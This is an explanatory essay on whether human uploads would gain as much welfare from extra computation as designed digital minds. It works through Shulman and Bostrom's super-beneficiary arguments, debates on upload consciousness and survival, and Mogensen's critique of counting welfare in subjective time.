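# Whether uploaded humans would gain as much welfare from extra computation as native digital minds

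## Uploads, native digital minds and the welfare a unit of computation buys

An upload, also called a "whole brain emulation" or "em", is a human mind that runs as a detailed software emulation of that person's brain. A native digital mind is a conscious or otherwise morally significant artificial mind that engineers design or train as software rather than copy from a brain. Both would need computation for every moment of experience. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than biological people can. In a footnote, they address the separate question of whether uploads could do the same.

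Whether uploads would gain as much welfare from extra computation as native digital minds affects how a society of humans and digital minds should divide its resources. Biological people have limited lifespans and a limited capacity for joy, so beyond some level, called the saturation point, extra resources add little or nothing to their welfare. If humans reach that point early, they could do well even if the human share, the part of all resources reserved for humans, were very small (Shulman and Bostrom mention 0.01% as a possibility). That reasoning might fail for an upload who kept benefiting from more computation, even though the upload would be a human or something very close to one.

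### How far emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. It contrasts this with a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on a person's diary may well write like the diarist, but if a friend asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up a memory. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

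An upload has to reproduce the brain's own workings, presumably including whatever makes people tire of pleasures. This takes extra computation, called emulation overhead, which a native design could avoid by doing the same work more directly. Nobody knows how large the overhead would be, partly because, as Zanichelli and colleagues stress, neuroscientists have not settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

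Nobody has uploaded a human being, or come close. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest complete brain map by number of neurons, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It has about 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. The largest volume of human tissue that anyone has mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Mapping a brain is also only the first step towards emulating it. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but scientists still have not managed to emulate its brain activity, as doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

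One prominent claim to the contrary came in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems (2026) called its virtual fruit fly "a real uploaded animal", while granting that it could not yet form long-term memories. The Carboncopies Foundation replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that programmers had already written the walking and grooming routines into the simulated body, and the brain model only switched them on and off. The foundation's test for an upload is whether the internal dynamics match those of the living brain and whether the model carries a particular individual's memories or synaptic strengths. That seems the right test for people too, since anyone who wanted to be uploaded would want to keep their own memories.

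Experts expect native digital minds to arrive before uploads. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, including brain emulations, and asked respondents to consider only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of a first digital mind was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050.

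Respondents gave brain simulations a median 88% chance of being capable of experience in principle, against 70% for machine-learning systems. But when Caviola and Saad asked which kind of digital mind would come first, machine learning got a median of 50% and brain simulation 15%. Several respondents cited large brain-simulation projects that had missed their goals. The sample probably included too many people who already take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad warn, and the forecast dates are now nearly two years old in a fast-moving field. The gap between the two kinds of mind is a more reliable finding than any of the dates.

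### Welfare and subjective time

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Hedonists hold that it is pleasure and the absence of suffering. On preference-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think that certain things are good for people regardless of their attitudes. The usual candidates are knowledge, achievement, friendship and moral virtue, and often pleasure as well. Shulman and Bostrom also consider an Aristotelian view on which welfare is flourishing, the exercise of a being's characteristic capacities.

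The choice of welfare theory affects which machines could have high welfare and how much computation they would need. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind whose one strong desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. On a simple preference theory, this mind has an excellent life with very little computation. On a hedonist theory, its welfare depends on whether it enjoys anything.

Any theory also needs a way to measure how long a life lasts. For software, this could be objective time, as measured by a clock, or subjective time, as measured by how much experience a mind goes through. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people do. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar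 year. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of what such a mind gains from extended life. However, one consideration that came up in Caviola and Saad's survey was that welfare might depend on objective duration instead.

### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain so much from every sacrifice others make that a utilitarian would have to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom find the name insulting to its bearers and use "super-beneficiary" instead, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more because it had a higher moral status. Derek Parfit had found it hard to imagine a single life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, though a population could in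 principle grow millions of times larger. Shulman and Bostrom answer that population size is only one of nine routes to creating super-beneficiaries, and that with so many routes, at least one will probably succeed.

They distinguish quantitative routes from "less certain" qualitative ones but do not sort all nine. In the list below, "quantity" marks a route that yields more experience from the same resources, and "quality" marks one that yields more welfare per hour of experience.

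1. Reproductive capacity (quantity). Software copies exactly and fast, so a population of digital minds could grow as quickly as people or machines could build hardware for it.
2. Cost of living (quantity). A digital mind needs no food and can make do with virtual goods. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would buy 120 times as much life.
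3. Subjective speed (quantity). Faster hardware fits more experience into each calendar year, and the gain can go to a mind that already exists.
4. Hedonic skew (quality). Evolution rations human pleasure through hunger, boredom and tolerance. A designer could leave the rationing out, so that a mind spent far more of its time at the pleasant end of the familiar scale.
5. Hedonic range (quality). Some minds might feel pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring and no single meal can gain it as much, so evolution may have had reason to make pain more intense than pleasure; an engineer would have no such reason.
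6. Inexpensive preferences (quality). Designers could give a mind desires that cost next to nothing to satisfy.
7. Preference strength (quality). A mind might want things more strongly than any human does. This is a shakier idea, because standard utility theory fixes the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, and comparing two agents takes some further common scale.
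8. Objective-list goods and flourishing (quality). Digital minds could know more than people, keep up more and deeper friendships, and pursue elaborate projects without flagging.
9. Mind scale (both). If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, many tiny minds would be the best buy, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones. It would be a coincidence if the optimum fell exactly at human size.

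The paths that depend on copying, low upkeep costs and speed require little more than that a mind be software, so they are open to uploads too. Most of the others require a mind designed differently from a human one, which an upload is not, at least at first. Shulman and Bostrom foresee good lives for machines, free of pain and disease and full of happiness and understanding. They allow in a footnote that enhanced or uploaded humans could at least partly share some of these benefits, but they don't develop the point.

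The experts in the 2025 survey were more sceptical about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Two differences weaken this as an objection to Shulman and Bostrom. They are describing technological maturity, which may come much later than that, and they define super-beneficiaries by efficiency, whereas the survey question was about each individual's capacity. A mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that needed a thousandth of the resources a human does would meet their definition but not the survey's. The same respondents did expect digital minds to have a large total capacity for welfare. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built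 by 2040, their median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

### What a unit of computation buys

Shulman and Bostrom give no formula for any of this, but a very simple one helps to keep the later arguments apart. Let *q*, the welfare rate, be welfare per hour of experience as the mind lives it. Let *c*, the running cost, be the computation needed for one such hour. Now run *N* minds at *s* times human speed for *T* hours by the clock. Between them they live through *N·s·T* hours of experience, so

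welfare = *N·s·T·q*

computation = *N·s·T·c*

and the welfare return to compute, which is the welfare gained per unit of computation spent on running a mind, comes to *q/c* on average. The number of minds, their speed and the running time all cancel. As long as *q* and *c* stay put, it makes no difference to the return whether the computation goes into speed or into copies.

In this invented example, an hour of an upload's experience takes 100 units of computation and yields 1 unit of welfare. An hour of a native digital mind's experience takes 20 units of computation, because there is no emulation overhead, and yields 5 units of welfare, because the mind is designed to be happier. Each arrangement below uses 240,000 units of computation over one day.

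| Arrangement | Hours of experience | Welfare | Return (*q/c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 upload at 100 times human speed | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.01 |
| 100 uploads at human speed | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.01 |
| 100 native minds at 5 times human speed | 12,000 | 60,000 | 0.25 |

The native minds come out 25 times ahead, with a factor of five from cheaper running and another five from better hours.

The example assumes that welfare is measured over subjective time, so a subjective hour counts the same at any speed, and that each copy is a separate subject whose welfare adds to the total. It also holds *q* and *c* fixed, though either could change. Shulman and Bostrom follow the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware up to speeds well above the human. Nearer the limits of the technology, each further increase would take more hardware,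 and *c* would rise. An upload that grew bored after a few subjective centuries would have a falling *q*. Its average welfare per unit of computation might still be fairly high even when an extra unit added almost none.

### Three meanings of "the same returns"

The claim that uploads would get the same returns from computation as native digital minds could be about the shape of the returns, their level, or who receives them.

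The claim about shape is that returns do not diminish. If the budget in the example doubles, the uploads' welfare doubles from 2,400 to 4,800, and the native minds' welfare doubles too. Neither kind has a saturation point. But returns are at "the same level" only if *q/c* is equal, and in the example the uploads' welfare never exceeds a twenty-fifth of the native minds', however large the budget grows.

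A weakness of the formula is that it doesn't account for who receives the welfare. In the first row of the table, one person has a hundred days of experience in a single day and receives all the extra welfare. In the second row, a hundred minds each have one day of experience. The totals are identical, but if the copies are new people, the person who was uploaded gains nothing from the other ninety-nine.

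Which meaning matters depends on why one is asking. A utilitarian choosing what to run on a new data centre should look at the level, and with these numbers would run only native minds. The shape and the recipient matter more to someone asking how much computation an uploaded person could go on putting to good use. A person who gains a little from every extra unit can always use more, even if another mind would have gained 25 times as much.

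## Three answers and the case for each

Uploads might gain as much welfare from extra computation as native digital minds, some but less, or none that benefits the human being who uploaded. Philosophers have defended parts of all three answers, but mostly while writing about other topics, so some of the numbered arguments below are reconstructions.

### Full parity

On this answer an upload is itself a digital mind, so whatever holds of software holds of it. Its best support comes from Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a long list of claims that they put forward "very tentatively". The argument goes like this:

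1. Native digital minds can turn computation into welfare efficiently because they are software.
2. An upload is software.
3. An upload is conscious, and the person survives as the upload.
4. Therefore an uploaded person can turn computation into welfare as efficiently as a native digital mind.

The second premise is true by definition. For the third, Bostrom and Shulman rely on substrate independence, the thesis that mental states can arise in many kinds of physical material as long as the system carries out the right computations. Neurons are one such material, and silicon chips could be another. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that the person could survive as the emulation, much as a patient survives a coma.

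Some of their other propositions support the first premise. They hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a program that runs in half the time produces the same amount of the same experience. They also hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. Neither claim depends on whether the program is an upload. They list extreme longevity, "superhappiness" and cognitive enhancement among the benefits that advanced AI could bring to humans, along with "orders of magnitude increases in subjective mental speed", the only one of these that requires uploading.

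Shulman had already argued in *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) that people alive today might one day reach "extreme welfare" by using computation to think faster. The essay responds to philosophers who conclude that the far future matters little because they think only people who will exist whatever we choose should count. If some of those people could live for a vast number of subjective years, the far future would matter a great deal even on that view. Shulman quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. Bostrom thought advanced technology could change this by using material resources to expand people's mental capacities and prolong their subjective lives indefinitely. If that is right, the human saturation point depends on present technology and could change. But the essay doesn't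 compare people with native digital minds, and people could gain enormously from computation while still gaining less than a native mind would from the same amount.

Two moral principles may seem to close the gap. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) declared substrate morally irrelevant and compared "carbon-chauvinism" to racism. Bostrom and Shulman now offer a more exact version for beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Two such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of (the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination) or only in how they came into existence (the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination).

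Bostrom and Shulman mention some possible exceptions. Mary Anne Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and babies. Shelly Kagan thinks a being's status can depend on what it might easily have been, so that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties.

Even without exceptions, the principles do little to support full parity. They give an upload the same moral status as a biological person or native mind that works the same way. But the interesting comparison is with native minds that work differently because engineers have designed them to be happier or to need less computation. The principles don't cover that comparison. They also concern status, which is how much a being's interests count, whereas the welfare return to compute is how much a being benefits from extra compute. Bostrom and Shulman give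 the example of a life-saving treatment that should perhaps go to a younger patient over an older one because the younger one would benefit more, even though the two have equal status.

So full parity depends on the first premise, which is only half true. A mind can run fast, copy itself and do without food because it is software, but whether it gets bored and how much computation an hour of its experience takes depend on its design. A defender of full parity can reply that engineers could edit an upload to add anything they could build into a native mind. That may be so, but full parity is then a claim about what an uploaded person could become after a great deal of editing.

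### Partial parity

According to the second answer, extra computation gives uploads more time and more copies, but they still gain welfare at a human rate, and running each one still takes as much computation as emulating a human brain requires.

1. A faithful upload works the way the person's brain worked, so an hour of its experience goes about as well as an hour of human life in similar circumstances.
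2. Working that way takes as much computation as emulating a brain takes.
3. Running a mind for longer, at a higher speed or in more copies doesn't require any change to how it works.
4. Therefore extra computation buys an upload more hours of life, each of human quality and each at the price of emulation.

In the earlier formula, *N*, *s* and *T* can all rise while *q* and *c* stay the same, so an upload's welfare returns from extra computation have the same shape as a native mind's but a different level.

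Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, provides some of the best support for the first premise, although his aim was to show that uploads would be conscious. He defends the view that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same pattern of causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever their material. If an upload has the same conscious states as the original brain, it also has the same pleasures. On a hedonist theory of welfare, the argument that uploads would be conscious therefore also implies that they would have a human welfare rate. Shulman and Bostrom seem to view uploads similarly. They suggest that people may owe different things to minds very unlike their own, but they exclude whole brain emulations, which they class as very similar to biological human minds.

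The extra time alone could be worth a lot. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate how long people would live if medicine abolished ageing but other causes still killed 0.13% of them each year, the death rate for Americans aged 30 to 31 in 2019. Life expectancy would be about 770 years, and the chance of reaching 10,000 about 0.0002%. An upload could go on for as long as someone kept the simulation running. Shulman and Bostrom come closest to stating partial parity in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they grant that some benefits could be "at least partially available" to enhanced or uploaded human beings. The footnote is attached to a sentence in the introduction about the good lives that machines could have, with "all manner of higher goods". The nine paths to superhuman welfare come later in the paper, so the footnote doesn't specify which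 of them are open to uploads.

The footnote commits Shulman and Bostrom to very little. They don't identify which benefits uploads could share or estimate how large that share could be. Since they write "enhanced or uploaded", a biological person on better drugs might be enough to make the footnote true. They also don't mention how much computation any of this would take, which a comparison of returns needs. Someone who believes in full parity can accept the footnote, because "at least partially" sets no upper limit. Only someone who thinks humans could never have any of these goods has to reject it.

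Partial parity is weakest in assuming that uploads stay faithful, since an upload that begins as an exact emulation needn't remain one. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to hold that a person would survive a complete overhaul of their cognitive system if it went one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious. They expect that technology could greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain for humans too, but perhaps at a higher cost than for newly designed minds. One reason they give, that brain surgery and elaborate drug treatments may be expensive or infeasible, at least in the near term, hardly applies to uploads. But they also warn that radical psychological changes could destroy a person's identity or other things people value about being human, and this applies equally to uploads. Partial parity therefore looks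 right for unaltered uploads. How far it holds for altered ones depends on how much a person can change and still exist to benefit.

### Doubts about whether an upload would be conscious

The third answer is that extra computation would do nothing for the human being who uploaded, either because the emulation has no experiences or because it is someone else. If it has no experiences, the computation produces no welfare on a hedonist theory, but if it is someone else, the computation still produces welfare for that person. A utilitarian deciding what to run on a data centre should therefore care whether the emulation has experiences, but not whether it is the same person as the human who uploaded.

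The argument against upload consciousness is short:

1. Only living organisms can be conscious.
2. An emulation running on a computer is not a living organism.
3. Therefore it is not conscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends something close to the first premise. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and challenges the assumption that computation is enough to produce it. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that if hedonism is true, an unconscious "zombie" simulation has no well-being, so in itself it is worth nothing to the person who uploads. Preference theories may allow it some well-being. Shulman and Bostrom note that attributing preferences to a machine doesn't require controversial assumptions about consciousness, so an unconscious upload might still have desires that could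 be satisfied. It is doubtful, though, that many people would want to upload if they expected the upload to be unconscious.

Chalmers replies with a thought experiment in which tiny machines replace the neurons in someone's brain one at a time, each responding to every input exactly as the old neuron did. The person behaves as before throughout and goes on claiming to be conscious. If the brain is unconscious once it is entirely artificial, consciousness must have vanished at some point during the replacement.

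Consciousness might have vanished suddenly when one particular part was replaced. But the machines could then replace that part in ten smaller steps, and so on, until consciousness depended on a single tiny component, which is very hard to believe. Or consciousness might have faded. In that case, at some stage the person saw only in black and white, say, while sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers also finds this implausible, because it requires a conscious being to be badly mistaken about its own experience. The remaining possibility is that consciousness stayed throughout.

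All of this assumes that the artificial parts do everything the old ones did. *Digital people*, an essay on the writer Holden Karnofsky's defence of conscious uploads, explains why the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks they couldn't. Besides passing signals to one another, neurons take part in the diffusion of small molecules through the brain, and they respond to blood flow and to whatever regulates their genes. A silicon part that copied only the signalling would change how the whole brain worked, and the person would start to behave differently. On this view, a material that did all the same things as neurons might support a mind, but the usual candidates would not do the same things.

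This objection is easier to answer for an upload than for an artificial neuron. Godfrey-Smith allows that a computer could simulate all this activity, and programmers could in principle include the molecules, the blood flow and the genes. But each extra layer of biology takes more computation, so the most natural way to defend upload consciousness means that uploads would gain less welfare from the same computation, relative to native minds. This defence also weakens Chalmers's argument because, as *Digital people* acknowledges, it is hard to see what series of small replacements would lead from a living brain to such a simulation.

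Karnofsky has another argument, endorsed in *Digital people*, that doesn't depend on the series. Karnofsky argues that a digital copy of him would reason just as he does from the same facts and conclude that it was conscious, so he would have no grounds for thinking it wrong. This argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks the copy is unconscious will deny that it has the same facts to reason from, because Karnofsky has experiences and the copy, on that view, has none.

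A different worry is that consciousness depends on more than a brain. Embodied theories tie it to regulating the body, feeling, and acting in an environment. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that this may be true and replies that the simulation should then include a virtual body and its surroundings. That seems a fair answer in principle, though it requires still more computation.

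The body may matter to welfare even if it isn't needed for consciousness. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a view on which the brain holds a person's lasting identity, in the form of long-term memories and personality, while the rest of the body mainly governs passing states such as moods and the effects of hormones. On this view, a generic virtual body would be enough if it gave the brain adequate feedback and the brain could adapt. It might be enough for the person to survive, but moods make a large difference to how well a life goes. An upload that kept all its memories could still be miserable if its hormonal system were badly modelled.

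The case for upload consciousness is still stronger than the case against it. Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and that nobody has found a difference in principle between brains and computers that would explain why only brains can produce it. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were also fairly confident that brain simulations could have experiences.

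### Doubts about whether the person would survive

Philosophers are much less confident that an upload would be the same person. Chalmers imagines that someone called Dave has a brain scan and that the scan leaves his brain unharmed. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave, with a claim to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. This leads to an argument against survival:

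1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain remains intact, then DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. Therefore DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.

An optimist can reject the second premise by holding that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That is BioDave if he exists, and DigiDave otherwise. But Dave's survival as DigiDave would then depend on what happened to a separate body. Chalmers prefers to treat the case as fission, in which one person divides into two. Derek Parfit held that someone who divides is not identical to either of the resulting people, but has the relation that matters in survival to both of them. If so, Dave could look forward to DigiDave's life much as he looks forward to his own old age.

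Gradual replacement gives the optimist a positive argument as well. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems unlikely that any single month's operation kills him, and if none does, the wholly artificial Dave of month 100 is still Dave. The surgeons could then do the work in hours, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it seems he should also survive an instant replacement of the whole brain. A pessimist can answer that he survives the slower procedures only because of their intermediate stages. A ship whose owners renew it plank by plank seems to remain the same ship, but a replica built from scratch arguably doesn't.

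Chalmers leans towards optimism. He would hesitate before a destructive upload but is reasonably confident that people could survive a gradual one. The difference matters in practice because many expect the first workable method to be destructive, with technicians freezing a brain, slicing it and scanning the slices.

Gustafsson and Kosonen think the more pressing question is whether an upload would have the relation to the original person that matters in survival, whether or not they are the same person. They distinguish psychological connectedness, a direct link such as remembering an earlier experience, from psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping links. An upload that lived for a very long time might discard its human memories to make room for more useful knowledge. Its later years would still count for the person who uploaded if continuity is what matters, but not if connectedness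 is. An upload running at a thousand times human speed could reach that stage within a few calendar years, so extra computation might soon stop benefiting the original person.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Some 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that this would be death, 27.5% thought it would be survival, and the rest gave other answers. Most of these philosophers therefore reject or lean against the claim, which Bostrom and Shulman state in a line, that people can survive as emulations. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds people out of new matter, and opinion was more evenly split, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. Doubts about machine consciousness may explain much of the difference, since a teletransporter produces a living brain. The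 comparison is rough because fewer people answered the uploading question.

Opinions on such cases closely follow people's theories of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of philosophers with a psychological theory of identity thought that people would survive the teletransporter, compared with 12% of those with a biological theory.

People who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival, are more optimistic. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them whether the best possible whole brain emulation would be a genuine revival. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would, and three more leaned that way (73% in total). Five (23%) at least leaned against, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny, and the respondents have a stake in the answer. They were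 recruited from a conference and its speakers' networks, and McKenzie and colleagues themselves warn of selection bias. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about uploading would remain enthusiastic. That is surely right, so asking the first uploads whether they had survived would not settle the matter.

### Where the answers part

Suppose that an upload would be conscious and would be the same person, or close enough for the person to care about its future. Whether full or partial parity is nearer the truth, and how much either is worth, then depends on five disputed points:

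- Does an hour of subjective time count for as much at a thousand times human speed as at normal speed? Both kinds of parity assume that it does, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has questioned whether felt duration matters in itself.
- How much computation does an hour of emulated life take, and could engineers reduce it without losing the person?
- Does a copy's welfare belong to the person who made the copy? On some views of branching identity, each branch becomes a distinct person at once.
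- Would an emulated brain tire of its pleasures as a biological one does? Uploading might make such limits easy to remove, though the economist Robin Hanson expects only modest tweaks to be possible at first.
- Could an upload grow into a much larger mind, with a greater capacity for welfare, and still be the person who uploaded?

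## Whether running faster gives an upload more welfare

An upload that ran at 1,000 times human speed for one pleasant calendar year would have a thousand good years measured in subjective time, but only one measured by the clock.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2014) describes how the world would look through a camera to an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. In the time a dropped coffee mug takes to fall, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. One second on the clock gives it about 17 minutes of experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask what should happen if a court sentences such an upload to four years in prison. Four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about 35 hours. Their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time holds that when the duration of an experience matters in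 itself, its subjective duration is what counts. They say they are formulating this principle, not arguing for it. Shulman and Bostrom cite the paper and adopt the same measure, but add little argument of their own.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) argues that the principle is unjustified. He denies that feeling longer makes a pain worse if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. He writes mostly about pain but expects his conclusions to hold for pleasure too.

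### What makes time feel long

Mogensen distinguishes felt duration from judged duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes may believe, both at the time and afterwards, that it lasted only five, but the mistake doesn't make them better off. So if subjective duration matters, it must be part of the experience and not just a belief about it. Psychologists have mostly studied the beliefs, but the two do seem to be distinct. For sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports of how fast time felt are unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted, though a relationship appears for longer sounds.

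An upload that always ran at 1,000 times human speed would presumably notice nothing odd about the passage of time. Mogensen first asks what changes in people when time feels unusually slow, and then whether its normal level could differ between minds. He considers two theories of what changes.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips propose that time feels slow when people's thoughts speed up relative to the events they perceive. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds this theory plausible. He thinks faster thoughts might make a pain more intense, for instance by leading the sufferer to expect the worst, but that if the intensity stays the same, the relative speed of thought doesn't affect how bad the pain is.

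That seems right for the driver, but when an upload runs faster, its pains and perceptions speed up along with its thoughts. If its virtual world runs at the same speed, its thoughts don't outpace the events around it. On Arstila and Phillips's theory, time would not feel slow to this upload, yet it would still go through 1,000 years of experience in a year. So even if Mogensen is right about racing thoughts, the 1,000 years might still count.

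The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film. A spinning wheel can seem to turn backwards on film because the camera catches it just short of each full rotation. People can see the same illusion without a camera in constant light, which suggests that human vision also takes samples. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme holds that each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer the more frames it fills.

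It is still unclear why more frames should make a pain worse. Perhaps the frame is the unit that pain comes in, so more frames contain more pain. Mogensen replies that minds with continuous experience seem possible, and that counting frames gives absurd results for them. If such a mind has a single unbroken experience each time it is awake, counting frames implies that eight hours of pain is no worse for it than one second. Another suggestion is that finer frames preserve brief peaks of pain that coarser frames average out. This would make a fluctuating pain worse if the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, but it wouldn't make a steady pain any worse.

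Mogensen's best explanation is that there are unconscious gaps between the frames. Say that each frame of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and the gap after it lasts *y*. If the gaps shrink when time feels slow, while the frames keep their length, then pain fills more of each second. But the gaps can't shrink below zero, so the pain can get worse by a factor of at most

(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

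If frames lasted 30 milliseconds and gaps lasted 70 (these numbers are invented), a pain could become at most about 3.3 times as bad. For it to become 1,000 times as bad, conscious moments would have to fill no more than a thousandth of ordinary waking life. Mogensen also points out that, on this explanation, the pain is worse only because it fills more clock time.

For an upload, even a factor of 3.3 is too high. Running an emulation 1,000 times faster would shorten both the frames and the gaps, to 0.03 and 0.07 milliseconds, so pain would still fill 30% of each second. If frames were instants with no duration, one could only count them, and the factor would be the full 1,000. Michael St. Jules suggested this in a comment on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his own paper. Mogensen called it an interesting objection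 that he would have to think about more. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish instantaneous frames from very short ones.

### One life at several speeds

For many people, the most persuasive argument for subjective time is a thought experiment about simulations. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record all of the activity in Simone's nervous system from her birth to her death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. One run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. If the simulations are conscious, each of these people has exactly the experiences Simone had. The argument continues:

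1. As far as welfare depends on how experiences feel, every run contains the same amount of it.
2. The best explanation is that felt duration is the right measure and clock duration isn't.
3. Therefore felt duration is probably the right measure.

Mogensen grants the second premise for the sake of argument and argues against the first. One could defend the first premise by saying that nobody living through a run could tell how fast it was going. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) relies on a similar principle, that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if they feel exactly alike.

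Mogensen argues that to say a person can't tell two long experiences apart, we need some way of pairing the moments of one with the moments of the other. If we pair moments by clock time, the runs are easy to tell apart, because after half an hour one Simone is middle-aged and another has just been born. Pairing them by subjective time makes the runs indistinguishable, but it seems to assume that subjective time is the one that matters. A more neutral proposal is that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is at least one way of pairing their moments so that the subject can't tell the two moments in any pair apart.

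In Mogensen's counterexample to this proposal, a mind feels a constant pain for either one second or two. Its memory covers only the few milliseconds it needs for a sense of the present. The function *f*(*t*) = 2*t* pairs each moment of the shorter pain with one in the longer pain, so 0.25 seconds goes with 0.5. The paired moments match perfectly, so the proposal implies that the two pains are indistinguishable, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

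The example refutes the proposal, but it compares two pains that run at the same speed. Each felt present lasts the same few milliseconds in both cases, so the two-second pain contains twice as many as the one-second pain. Someone who believes in subjective time would therefore also say that the longer pain is twice as bad. A real test would compare the one-second pain with the same pain run at half speed, so that each felt present lasts twice as long. It is much less obvious that the slower pain would be worse.

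Another defense of the first premise is that every run carries out the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, goes through a series of steps, and the model doesn't specify how long any step takes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same point about models of digital computation in general. If minds are computations, it may seem that clock time can't matter to them.

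Mogensen replies that this is a well-known gap in the models. Thinking and feeling happen in real time, so a full account of them has to include timing. The fact that a simplified model omits timing doesn't show that it is irrelevant to welfare. Some philosophers sympathetic to computational theories have moved closer to his view. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a proposal by O'Ritchie and Klein to treat correct timing as part of what certain computations are.

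### Replies to Mogensen

Mogensen's reply works against an argument from Turing machines, but the intuition about Simone doesn't depend on them. Imagine two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, except that everything in one happens twice as fast. It is hard to believe that the slower brain suffers twice as much. This description includes the exact difference in timing, so it is up to the defender of clock time to explain why that difference matters to welfare.

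A reader of Mogensen's summary made a similar point about hardware. When engineers lower a chip's clock speed, signals still cross the chip as fast as before, and only the wait before the next step gets longer. That wait seems no more relevant to welfare than a period of unconsciousness.

Gravitational time dilation provides a more realistic case, but it doesn't count against Mogensen's view. Clocks run slower near a massive body, and *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* (2020) imagines a choice between two spacecraft that will orbit different massive bodies. Life aboard one would be shorter in Earth time, but correspondingly more would happen in each Earth hour. It would be odd to choose the other craft just for the extra Earth time. Mogensen can agree, because he would time a pain with a clock that travels with the sufferer, and that clock would show the same duration on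 either craft.

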